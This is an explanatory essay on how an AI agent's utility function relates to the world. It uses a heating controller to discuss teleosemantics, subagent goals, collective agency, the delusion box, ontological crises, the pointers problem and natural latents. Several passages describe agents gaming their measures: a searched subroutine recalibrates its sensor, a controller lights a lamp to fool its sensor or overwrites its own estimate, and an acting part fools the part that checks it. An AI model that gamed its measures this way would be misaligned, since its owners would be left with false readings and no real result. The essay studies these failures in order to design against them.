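V depends only on the command and the valve, so it is the same in sun and cloud. In cloudy weather, the valve position with the higher V also has the higher U. In sunny weather, it has the lower U, and a jammed motor, which fails completely by V, would have kept the room at exactly 20°C.

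The same thing can happen even when every message arrives. The planner with the stuck bit idles when heating would bring the room to 20°C, so a valve subroutine that follows its commands perfectly keeps the room cold. Maximising V therefore serves U only if the command is recent and the planner is right, and the subroutine can't check either.

We could say that the subroutine has its own goal, which sometimes conflicts with U. We could also say that its job was always to give the room the heat it needs, and that it failed when the sun came out. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the subroutine is for. Philosophers have argued about much the same question about frogs.

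### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system produces a signal when such a thing appears, and the signal could mean "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories that say a signal's meaning depends on the function of the mechanisms that make or use it. Most of these theories say that a biological part's function is whatever effect explains why natural selection kept it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose function is to secrete saliva.

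This definition doesn't settle the frog's case. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined an environment in which all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so natural selection can't favour a detector of one over a detector of the other. Even where the two don't always coincide, selection favoured a whole chain of effects, in which the detector responded to small dark things and so helped the frog to catch them, eat, survive and reproduce.

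Karen Neander argues that the frog's signal means there is something small, dark and moving, which is an early link in this chain. Selection can only have favoured responses that the frog's ancestors could make, and a frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutritional value. She adds a condition to rule out even earlier links, such as a pattern of light on the retina. The visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

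Ruth Millikan interprets the signal by looking at the mechanism that uses it. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, and in the past it did this only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means "frog food", even though frogs can't see whether something is nutritious.

If an experimenter rolls a small dark pellet past the frog, the signal is false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's, and the frog is merely unlucky. Neander's theory still allows some error. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its signals are then false.

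Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a liking for red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red things, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are no snorf around, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence.

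A designer installed the valve subroutine, so we can ask the designer what it is for instead of guessing at its evolutionary history. Answers like Neander's and Millikan's both still apply. The subroutine compares c and p and produces a number for the motor to act on. After the message gets lost, this number is 0. On an answer like Neander's, the 0 means that the valve matches the command, which is true. On an answer like Millikan's, the 0 means whatever has to be true for the motor to do its job of heating the room properly, namely that the room is getting the right amount of heat, which is false.

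An engineer who accepts Neander's answer will test the subroutine on a workbench, find nothing wrong with it, and look for the fault elsewhere. I think hers is the better guide to which utility function we should ascribe to a part, because it mentions only things the part can respond to and so predicts what the part will do. Millikan's is a better guide to why anybody would install the part. (Some philosophers see no need to choose. Dennett thinks this sort of indeterminacy is harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness.)

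In both theories, a part's job depends on its history. If the same instructions came together by accident, the resulting subroutine would move valves just as well, but it would have no job and so could not fail at one. An engineer can therefore find V by experimenting on the subroutine, but experiments on the subroutine alone will not show what it is for.

### The radio and the block

The rest of the program may contain better evidence. In one example from an online discussion of AI alignment, a robot moving one object into storage has to grip another, B, along the way. The program records the current state (B isn't gripped) and the goal (B is gripped), and a plan generator suggests turning on a radio and then gripping B. The program checks that this plan would bring it closer to the goal, carries it out, and repeats the process until the robot has gripped B.

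The plan generator seems to be bad at its job because the radio does nothing for the robot's grip, but this assumes we know what its job is.

The variable names ("state", "goal", "suggested plans") are one clue to the program's goal, if they are accurate. The loop is another, and it would be useful even if the names were gibberish. The program keeps calling the generator until the robot has gripped B and then stops, which suggests that the goal was to grip B.

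However, the condition that ends a loop isn't always the program's goal. A smoke alarm's program also repeats until it detects smoke, but its goal isn't smoke. The robot's program differs in that it tests the generator's plans and keeps those that bring "B is gripped" closer, whereas nothing in the smoke alarm selects actions that produce smoke. This makes the test the best of these clues. We still have to assume that the program keeps plans because they are good by its standards, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought nobody could learn that sort of assumption from observation alone.

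These clues show what the generator's job is, but not whether the radio is a mistake. Suppose a higher level of the program gives 10 points for gripping B and deducts 1 point for each step. The plan with the radio scores 8 and a plan without it would score 9, so the generator has produced the worse plan. Now suppose there is no deduction for steps, but the higher level gives 3 points for having the radio on. The plan with the radio then scores 13 and the plan without it scores 10, so the generator has produced the better plan. The generator's code, the loop and the test are the same in both cases.

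If the program can modify itself, the extra step may be deliberate. A part that monitors resource use may have checked the generator and left the step in because the waste was too small to be worth fixing, or a part that scores the radio may have added it. Similarly, a heating system's valve subroutine might open the valve fully once a week in summer and then shut it again. This lowers V, but the designer may have added the step to stop the valve from seizing up. In that case, removing it to raise V could let the valve seize and leave the house without heating in October.

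A subroutine's job is to achieve whatever the code that calls it needs, including requirements that nobody wrote into the subroutine. Once an engineer knows the jobs of all the parts, she can estimate the goal of the whole. This is somewhat circular, because she also needs the goal of the whole to tell whether a part is doing its job well. Each answer helps her work out the others, but more than one set of answers may fit. No code calls the top level of the hierarchy, so there she has to ask what the owner bought the machine for.

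### Why not give every part the whole goal?

Even if the valve subroutine causes trouble because it lacks U, giving it U doesn't work in general, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. Designers split up a task because its parts are easier than the whole. A machine that builds houses shouldn't contain a part whose only goal is to build stairs, since that part might ruin the house to improve the stairs. The part should pursue its goal in the context of the house, without becoming a second house-builder.

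A valve subroutine that maximised U would need the room's temperature, a model of how the room warms up, and a planner to compare valve positions. It would then be another heating controller, and would need its own subroutine to move the valve.

Demski and Garrabrant say that a subgoal should instead "point back" to the main goal. For example, the planner could put an expiry time on every command, so that the subroutine maximises V for ten minutes and then shuts the valve unless a new command arrives. This limits the damage from a lost message, and the subroutine still doesn't need a thermometer. But a broken cable would now leave the house cold all night.

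Specifying what counts as success is harder. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to get a part to do X rather than "convince the wider system" that it is doing X. V depends on the valve's position, but the program has only the position sensor's reading.

Suppose a programmer searches through thousands of short programs for the valve subroutine with the highest total of V, scored once a second, instead of writing one by hand. The programs can run the motor and recalibrate the position sensor. The valve starts shut and the command is 100%. One program runs the motor, which opens the valve by five percentage points a second, so it scores −100, then −95, and so on, totaling −1,050. Another recalibrates the sensor so that a shut valve reads 100%, so it scores −100 in the first second and 0 after that. The search keeps the second program, and the room cools to 17°C.

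The search picks the highest score, as the programmer intended, but the score depends on a reading that the candidates can change. A candidate can therefore score well by recalibrating the sensor, even though no part of the system is trying to deceive anybody. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises it. The programmer could expose this candidate by scoring all of them on the room's temperature instead. But a room takes much longer to warm up than a valve takes to open, and scoring this way would defeat the main reason for giving the part its own goal, which was to avoid dealing with the room.

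Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem in an agent with two parts. One part tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other acts on the world and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to change the world. They admit that treating the parts as separate agents isn't very realistic, but they draw from it the sensible rule that a design shouldn't rely on its parts being about equally powerful. A generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other, can break this rule, because if one network gets too strong, the other stops receiving useful feedback.

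The problem may not be very difficult when people design every part. A handwritten valve subroutine that can only run the motor won't recalibrate anything. Demski and Garrabrant expect more trouble when designers have split a task as far as they can and have to search for the remaining parts, because the search may produce a part with a learned goal that nobody chose.

### When two parts count as one agent

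So far we have started with a whole and asked about its parts. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start with the parts and ask when we can treat them as a single agent. They use the mechanised causal models described earlier, in which a part's decision rule is a variable that can respond to changes elsewhere.

One definition counts a part as an agent with a given utility function if its rule is a best response in every situation the model allows, meaning that no other rule would give it higher expected utility given how everything else behaves. Every part passes this test for a utility function that scores all outcomes equally, so a *non-trivial* agent must also respond differently to the same inputs in at least two situations. This excludes a rock, but a part that changes its rule for no good reason counts as a non-trivial agent with that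 same utility function, so we still have to choose a utility function that predicts something.

They then compare a detailed model of the parts with a simpler model. Let y be a change to the detailed model, let ω translate such changes into the simpler model's terms, and let τ translate outcomes. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers:

τ(outcome of y in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(y) in the simpler model

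In other words, we get the same result whether we change the parts and then summarise what happens, or summarise the change and use the simpler model to work out what happens. If the outcomes are uncertain, the probabilities have to match. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simpler model corresponds to some change to the parts. Several parts form a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents them as one agent.

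One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common design for machines that learn from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its own utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. We can build a heating controller this way, with U as the reward. The critic predicts −1 for heating and −3 for idling, so the actor chooses heating.

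Neither part maximises U. The critic would meet its own goal just as well by correctly predicting that the room will reach 35°C, and the actor would follow the critic's predictions even if they were wrong. But if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the "heat" command takes the room to 14°C. Once the critic has learned this, it predicts −6 for "heat" and −3 for idling, and the actor idles. A simpler model, with no critic and a single agent that maximises U, correctly predicts the machine's choice with either the heater or the cooler.

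Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model is a strong abstraction of a one-step actor-critic system whose critic makes the best possible predictions. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted both a two-agent and a one-agent diagram of such a system, and the proof gives a reason to accept the one-agent diagram. It also explains why the system as a whole has an incentive to influence its surroundings, even though a standard method for finding incentives suggests that neither part has one.

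### A shared goal isn't enough

The actor and the critic form one agent although their goals differ, but two parts with identical goals might not. An example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues has a valve and a pump, each with its own controller. Each controller gets 2 points if the valve is open and the pump is running, 1 point if the valve is shut and the pump is off, and 0 points otherwise.

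Suppose the valve is shut and the pump is off. If only the valve controller opens its valve, or only the pump controller starts its pump, the score falls from 1 to 0. Each controller is already making its best response to the other, so they can stay like this forever. A single agent that controlled both would open the valve and start the pump. The single-agent model therefore predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

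The answer changes if each controller assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. They will then open the valve and start the pump, and the two together count as one agent. So even if a designer could fit the whole goal, U, into both the valve and pump subroutines, the two subroutines might still fail to act as one machine that maximises U.

### When no collective agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that no strong abstraction can represent a group as a non-trivial agent if the group's parts never change their decision rules, whatever happens elsewhere. The result assumes that the translation keeps every distinction between the inputs to the group's decision. It holds because parts with fixed rules respond to the same inputs in the same way before and after any change to their surroundings, and if the translation loses no information about those inputs, the group must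 do so too.

The planner and the valve subroutine in the ordinary heating controller are fixed programs. If we treat the dial setting as one of their inputs, the result implies that connecting them doesn't create a non-trivial agent. The result no longer applies if the group also includes an engineer who would reprogram the controller for a different boiler.

A coarse description can make a machine seem to adapt when only its inputs have changed. Suppose a controller opens its heating valve whenever the room is below 15°C, and an observer records only whether the room is below 20°C. In a mild autumn, 10% of the "below 20°C" readings might also be below 15°C, and in a hard winter, 60% might be. The observer sees the controller heat a cold room 10% of the time in autumn and 60% of the time in winter, and may conclude that it has adapted to the season, even though its program is the same all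 year.

Exact abstractions are probably rare outside simple examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured approximate ones. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as one agent. The table compares that model's average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from assuming the change has no effect.

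| Voting rule | One agent per country | Assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, and the country maximises total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The low error in the top row was expected because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same mathematical form as the function the model assigns to a country. Nothing guaranteed a low error for median voting, so its low error is better evidence that people can form something like a single agent without sharing a goal. The high error in the bottom row is harder to interpret because no model can predict which citizen a lottery will pick. The error may be due as much to chance as to a lack of collective agency.

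### Agents made of agents

Some researchers want a theory of agency that is "scale-free", meaning it applies equally to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. *Hierarchical Agency* requires the objects at every level of such a theory to be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The work on causal abstraction does meet it, since its simpler models contain agents of the same kind as its detailed ones.

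An independent researcher has sketched a different theory, called coalitional agency, in which every agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate. The theory starts from an objection to the usual way of combining utility functions, which is to take their weighted average. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under some plausible assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility has a utility function that is a weighted average of its members' utility functions.

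Suppose two people have ten cakes to share. Each person's utility is the number of cakes they get, and the group's utility is a weighted sum of the two. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, giving all the cakes to the first person scores 6, an even split scores 5, and giving them all to the second person scores 4, so the group gives everything to the first person. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the group has no preference among them. No weights make an even split the single best option.

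Tossing a coin for the cakes has two problems. A group that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a reason to back out. Each person might also lie about their preferences. The proposed solution is for subagents to agree on a procedure that none of them can exploit, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. In the fuller version, the subagents use a prediction market to form the coalition's beliefs, auctions to choose its plans, and votes to settle its values.

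Critics of the proposal defended weighted averages. If the two people don't yet know which of them will be cheaper to supply with cake, both may agree that the cheaper one gets it all, because each can then expect slightly more cake on average. The proposer accepted this, but replied that real bargainers would misreport their costs, and that whoever got no cake would abandon the agreement. This seems right about people, but coalitional agency has no theorem comparable to those about causal abstraction, and its proposer calls the work vague and tentative.

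The two approaches also seem to disagree about what counts as one agent. The voting system suggested for coalitional agency chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote, which is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen voter decide. Under this rule, the one-agent model of a country did worse than assuming no effect. Bargaining before the vote might reduce the randomness, because voters could agree to back a compromise. But a coalition that decides by lottery would still count as an agent on the coalitional view, even though there may be no single utility function that predicts its choices.

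For the heating controller, causal abstraction is the more useful approach. The valve subroutine can't bargain or back out of an agreement, and we can test by experiment whether a model that uses only U predicts the whole machine's behaviour. The people who share the house are more like a coalition. Suppose three of them each vote for a temperature, and every evening the controller draws one vote as its target. Each evening it maximises −|x − t|, where t is the vote drawn. No single function of temperature fits its behaviour over a month, so a designer who tells it to preserve its utility function has to specify whether this means the current evening's function or the rule for drawing votes.

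## How can a goal keep referring to the same things when the description of the world changes?

Suppose somebody mounts a small lamp beside the heating controller's sensor and lets the controller switch it on. The controller now has three plans on a cold evening. It can heat the room to 21°C or idle and leave it at 17°C, as before. It can also idle and switch on the lamp, which warms the sensor to 20°C while the room stays at 17°C.

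If U is about the sensor's reading, the lamp gets the best possible score, 0, and the controller picks it. If U is about the room, the lamp gets −3 and the controller heats the room instead. The candle was under the sensor by accident, but the controller can choose the lamp.

### Four things to score

An agent's utility function can assign numbers to its actions, its observations, its internal states or the states of its environment, or to some mixture of these. The table adds a fourth plan to separate all four. Under this plan the controller idles and writes the number 20 into the memory cell that holds its estimate of the room's temperature. (Otherwise it copies this estimate from the sensor.)

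| Domain | Function | Heat | Idle | Lamp | Overwrite the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 for opening the valve, 0 for anything else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observations | −\|sensor reading − 20\| | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Internal states | −\|stored estimate − 20\| | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment | −\|room temperature − 20\| | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A controller with the first function would heat in August too. The other three functions rank heating and idling the same way, so we can't distinguish them using a record of evenings from before the lamp arrived.

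The controller's behaviour with the lamp doesn't fully show what its utility function is about either. A controller that never touches the lamp may have a function about the room, or one about observations that includes a penalty of 1,000 for seeing the lamp come on. The second function needs a special clause for every trick that could fool the sensor, which is a reason to prefer the first, but only for people who already favour simple explanations.

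An agent's behaviour occasionally rules out a domain for its utility function. Suppose a world consists of one switch, and an agent flips it at every step. If the agent's utility function scored only the switch's position, and scored one position higher than the other, the agent would leave the switch in the higher-scoring position. So either the agent is indifferent between the positions or its function scores something else, such as the act of flipping.

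### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of the lamp, which they called a delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) explains that at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a function d. The environment produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o) instead. The lamp is a delusion box with only one possible d, which turns every reading into 20°C.

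Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations will use the box. Let the reward run from 0 to 1, let r be the average reward the agent can earn honestly, and let P be its probability that the box exists. Then:

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The second line uses the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. Even so, using the box is better once P is above 1/(2 − r). For an agent that earns 0.9 honestly, this threshold is about 0.91, and the agent can raise P above it by trying the box a few times.

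They made similar arguments about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their next observation, but argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use the box. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, but the lamp example makes it hard to deny that a function of readings gives its highest score to the best reading, however the agent gets it.

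### Scoring a model of the room

Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its record of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the variables in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all z

Here h is the record, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Suppose the controller has switched on the lamp, so that its sensor reads 20°C whatever the room's actual temperature, and the model assigns equal probability to room temperatures of 17°C and 21°C. The score is then 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−1) = −2. The lamp can't raise this to 0, because the model includes the lamp's effect on the sensor.

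This works only if the record includes actions. A sensor reading of 20°C is a good sign if the record shows that the valve has been open for an hour, but uninformative if it shows that the lamp has just come on.

In one of Hibbard's two small examples, an agent directly observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It can do this on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrote its own observations of the variable, it would lose track of the value and average 0.5, so it chooses not to. In general, an agent of this kind does better when its estimates are accurate, which requires it to keep observing.

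These are examples, and Hibbard didn't prove a theorem covering a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception, which is that in a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model gains nothing from further observations, so it has no reason to protect or corrupt them.

The designer has another difficulty, which is that the utility function has to exist before the agent has learned the model it refers to. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows:

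1. The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and can program both the model and a utility function over it.
2. The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world here.
3. The designer knows nothing about the environment, and a model-based utility function is impossible.

In the second case, the designer writes a specification, which the agent compares with its model of the world once it has one. The specification might include text, photographs, sounds or tables of numbers. For the heating controller, it could be a floor plan with the words "the temperature of the air in this room". If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails, or it keeps learning in case a match appears later.

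Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm without giving its details, which are much of the problem. A learned model of a house could contain one variable for the air around the sensor, another for the air at head height and a third for the average over the past hour, and all three would fit the words of the specification fairly well. The agent may also have to repeat the matching whenever it improves its model.

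### A fifth square in the corridor

An agent can only have values about things its model includes. The introductory page *Values* notes that some changes to the model may therefore leave the old utility function meaningless. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's ontology, its stock of objects and properties, has changed.

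A designer could avoid such a crisis by defining the utility function over observations alone, since an agent with fixed sensors always has the same set of possible observations. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. He instead tries to translate the utility function from the old model into the new one.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The old utility function has no entry for a fifth square, so before the agent can plan, it needs a new function, which de Blanc's procedure finds.

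1. Write each model as a set of tables. For each action, one table T gives the probability of every next state from every current state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Propose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over the old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way.
3. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. For example, take a new state, translate it into old states with φ, move right in the old model, translate the result back with φ⁻¹, and compare it with what the new model predicts for moving right. Do the same for observations.
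4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is:

Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), where each Σ runs over the actions

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first. (The printed formula has an extra map in the two observation terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

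The table shows the best map De Blanc found in ten runs of a simple search, each from a random starting point. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New square | Old squares assigned by φ | Utility for de Blanc's goal | Utility if the old squares are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
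| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as its designer would surely have wanted. The second goal also translates sensibly, with the new middle square halfway between its neighbours.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but the middle square maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and to each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36. The old model had no middle square, so translating into it loses some of what distinguishes that square from its neighbours.

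He describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same. The search can also settle on a poor map, since it found several that no small adjustment would improve.

The lamp example shows another weakness. Suppose the controller's old model has a cold state, in which the sensor reads 17°C, and a comfortable state, in which it reads 20°C. The controller then learns of a third state, in which the room is cold but the lamp makes the sensor read 20°C. The term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) favours pairing states that produce the same reading, so it tends to match the new state to "comfortable", which scores 0. The terms for actions may count against this match, because a lit sensor responds differently when the valve opens. But the formula doesn't represent whether the designer cared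 about the room or the reading, so the procedure could produce a utility function over observations, which de Blanc wanted to avoid.

One participant in an online discussion objected to imposing a translation from outside. In their view, the agent, or the person it serves, has preferences about how to reinterpret a goal, so a general formula for matching models could give an answer that the agent or person would reject. The corridor example doesn't test this objection, because nearly everybody would reinterpret the goal the same way.

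### Temperature after a change of physics

De Blanc also mentions an agent that knows only classical physics and tries to hold a region at a particular temperature. If its designers give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be obvious how to score a state. The same difficulty arises without quantum theory if we give the heating controller a model of the room's air as molecules.

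At first the translation looks easy. In a gas at a single temperature T, measured in kelvins, the mean energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is:

E = (3/2) × k × T

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 20°C, or 293.15 kelvins, this is about 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and each extra degree adds about 2.07 × 10⁻²³ joules. So the designer's function becomes:

U = −|E − 6.07 × 10⁻²¹| / (2.07 × 10⁻²³)

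A room at 17°C has a mean energy of about 6.01 × 10⁻²¹ joules and still scores −3. The new function contains no temperatures, yet it gives every evenly heated room the same score as before.

Suppose a heater and an open window leave half of the room at 0°C and the other half at 40°C. The old model had only one variable for the room's temperature, so it couldn't represent this state. At least three translations of the old utility function match it when the room's temperature is uniform, but they assign different utilities to this state.

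| Translation | Whole room at 21°C | Half at 0°C, half at 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| Average the temperature over the room, then score it | −1 | 0 |
| Average the energy over all the molecules, then score it | −1 | −1.4 |
| Score each half, then average the scores | −1 | −20 |

(The middle row differs from the top one because cold air is denser. At equal pressure the cold half holds about 15% more molecules, so the average molecule has the energy it would have at 18.6°C.)

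The choice of translation affects what the controller does. With the top row's function, it ranks a room with one freezing half and one sweltering half above a room at 21°C throughout. Anyone who has to sit in the room would choose the bottom row because they know what the heating is for. The formula −|room temperature − 20| never contained that information, and didn't need to while each room had a single temperature. Philosophers who argue about what the frog's detector represents face a similar problem, because the cases that shaped the detector don't distinguish between the candidates.

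A designer could make the function conditional on the model. U would apply as long as the air is within a degree or so of a single temperature, and otherwise the controller would ask its owner or fall back on some other function. This would at least keep an agent from blindly extending its old goal. For example, if it valued states of a three-dimensional world and then learned that the world has four dimensions, it wouldn't count the infinitely many three-dimensional states in a four-dimensional one and conclude that it had infinite utility. The drawback is that someone has to guess in advance which assumptions might fail and specify what should happen if they do.

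### The pointers problem

An agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one faces this difficulty, and so does a machine that is supposed to serve a person whose model differs from its own.

People mostly care about things they don't observe directly. A homeowner feels warm or cold and sees a number on a display, but may want the pipes to stay intact, the tenant upstairs to be comfortable and the house to be warm when nobody is in it. These are latent variables, which the homeowner infers from observations. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked which variables in the environment or in another agent's model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in somebody's head. He called this the pointers problem. A short note on *the pointers problem* uses the example of a chair. For a model to be useful, some function has to map the chair in the model to the chair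 in the world, and the problem is to find that function.

People's goals are about the world, but they are defined in terms of people's own models of it, which may be wrong. Consider a controller acting for a homeowner who wants the tenant to *be* comfortable, and would not be satisfied with merely believing it. "The tenant's comfort" is a variable in the owner's model. Suppose the owner also wants the ghost in the attic to be warm. If the controller adopts the owner's model, it will plan for a ghost that doesn't exist. If it uses its own, more accurate model, nothing in that model corresponds to the ghost, so it can't evaluate that part of the owner's utility function.

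Asking the owner to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. A controller might learn from how its owner ranks photographs of possible winters. If the owner gives a low rank to any house with frost on the inside of its windows, the controller could learn either that the house should be warm or that frost should stay out of the photographs. The rankings reflect only the owner's estimate of how good each winter is, and the controller can raise that estimate without improving the winter.

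The owner's behaviour contains even less information. Hibbard's u(h) averages over the hidden states, so it depends only on actions and observations. An agent that maximises it makes the same choices as one that cares about the hidden states, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the agent values the room or a complicated function of readings. Choices also can't reveal what somebody wants for people they can never affect.

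*The Pointers Problem*, a later post of clarifications, uses Goodhart's law to argue that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, because optimising it pushes towards the cases where it is wrong. In the lamp example, the sensor's reading might stay within half a degree of the room's temperature over a thousand ordinary evenings. The lamp is the one plan for which the reading is three degrees out, and a controller that maximises the reading's score will pick that plan every time.

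Some people think language models have largely removed the problem. Someone who asks a current language model to keep the living room warm would be surprised if it proposed to heat the thermometer, and nobody had to define "living room" mathematically to achieve this. Wentworth's defenders reply that the machine may well contain a variable for what the owner means, but a designer still has to find it and connect the machine's goal to it. A machine that gets a reward whenever its owner presses a button marked "satisfied" could understand the request perfectly and still aim to get the button pressed.

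One critic proposed splitting the problem into two parts, finding the corresponding variable and getting the machine to care about it, and calling only the first part the pointers problem. The success of language models is good evidence that the first part is easier than it looked, but much weaker evidence about the second.

Another proposal is for agents that don't yet know which model is right. The designer fixes one coarse model that includes the variables that matter and defines the utility function U on it. Every more detailed hypothesis the agent considers must include a map f from its own states to the coarse ones, and the utility function under that hypothesis is U(f(state)). Because every hypothesis includes this map, the agent can learn any amount of physics and still apply U.

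In the heating controller's coarse model, the room would have a temperature that rises when the valve is open. A hypothesis about molecules could include either the top row's or the bottom row's translation of the split room, provided that the translation fits how the temperature changes in the coarse model. The two resulting hypotheses might also predict the same observations. The person who proposed this approach recognised the difficulty and left open what such an agent could be sure of learning.

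### Variables that survive translation

It would help to know in advance which variables will still exist in somebody else's model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. They prove a result about when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

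Their answer uses two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 17°C or 21°C. X₁ gives the temperature of the air by the window and whether that air is drifting left or right, and X₂ gives the same information about the air by the door. The two drifts are random and unrelated. The room's temperature is a natural latent because we can read it off either observation and, once we know it, neither observation helps us predict the other.

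Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The mediating variable has to contain everything the two observations share, which includes whatever we can work out from either one alone. So if Bob's latent variable explains the link between the window and the door, Alice can recover the temperature from it. Bob's variable might be the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the mean energy of a molecule, or the temperature together with the drift by the window.

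By the second theorem, if both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's *only* if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice had used the temperature together with the drift by the window, Bob could have used the temperature alone, and the drift would have been lost. An earlier post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, gave a slightly weaker guarantee that allowed some independent noise in the translation.

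Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

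Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated chunks of the gas all have the same temperature and are otherwise close to independent. This partly answers de Blanc's question about quantum physics. If the new theory makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common, it must contain something from which we can recover the temperature, even if it contains no atoms.

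It also gives a designer a way to rule out the lamp. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large regions of air well away from the sensor. The lamp changes the sensor's reading but not the variable that these regions share, so a controller that scores this variable can't improve its score by using the lamp. Wentworth and Lorell stress that somebody still has to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Here that means choosing the regions of air.

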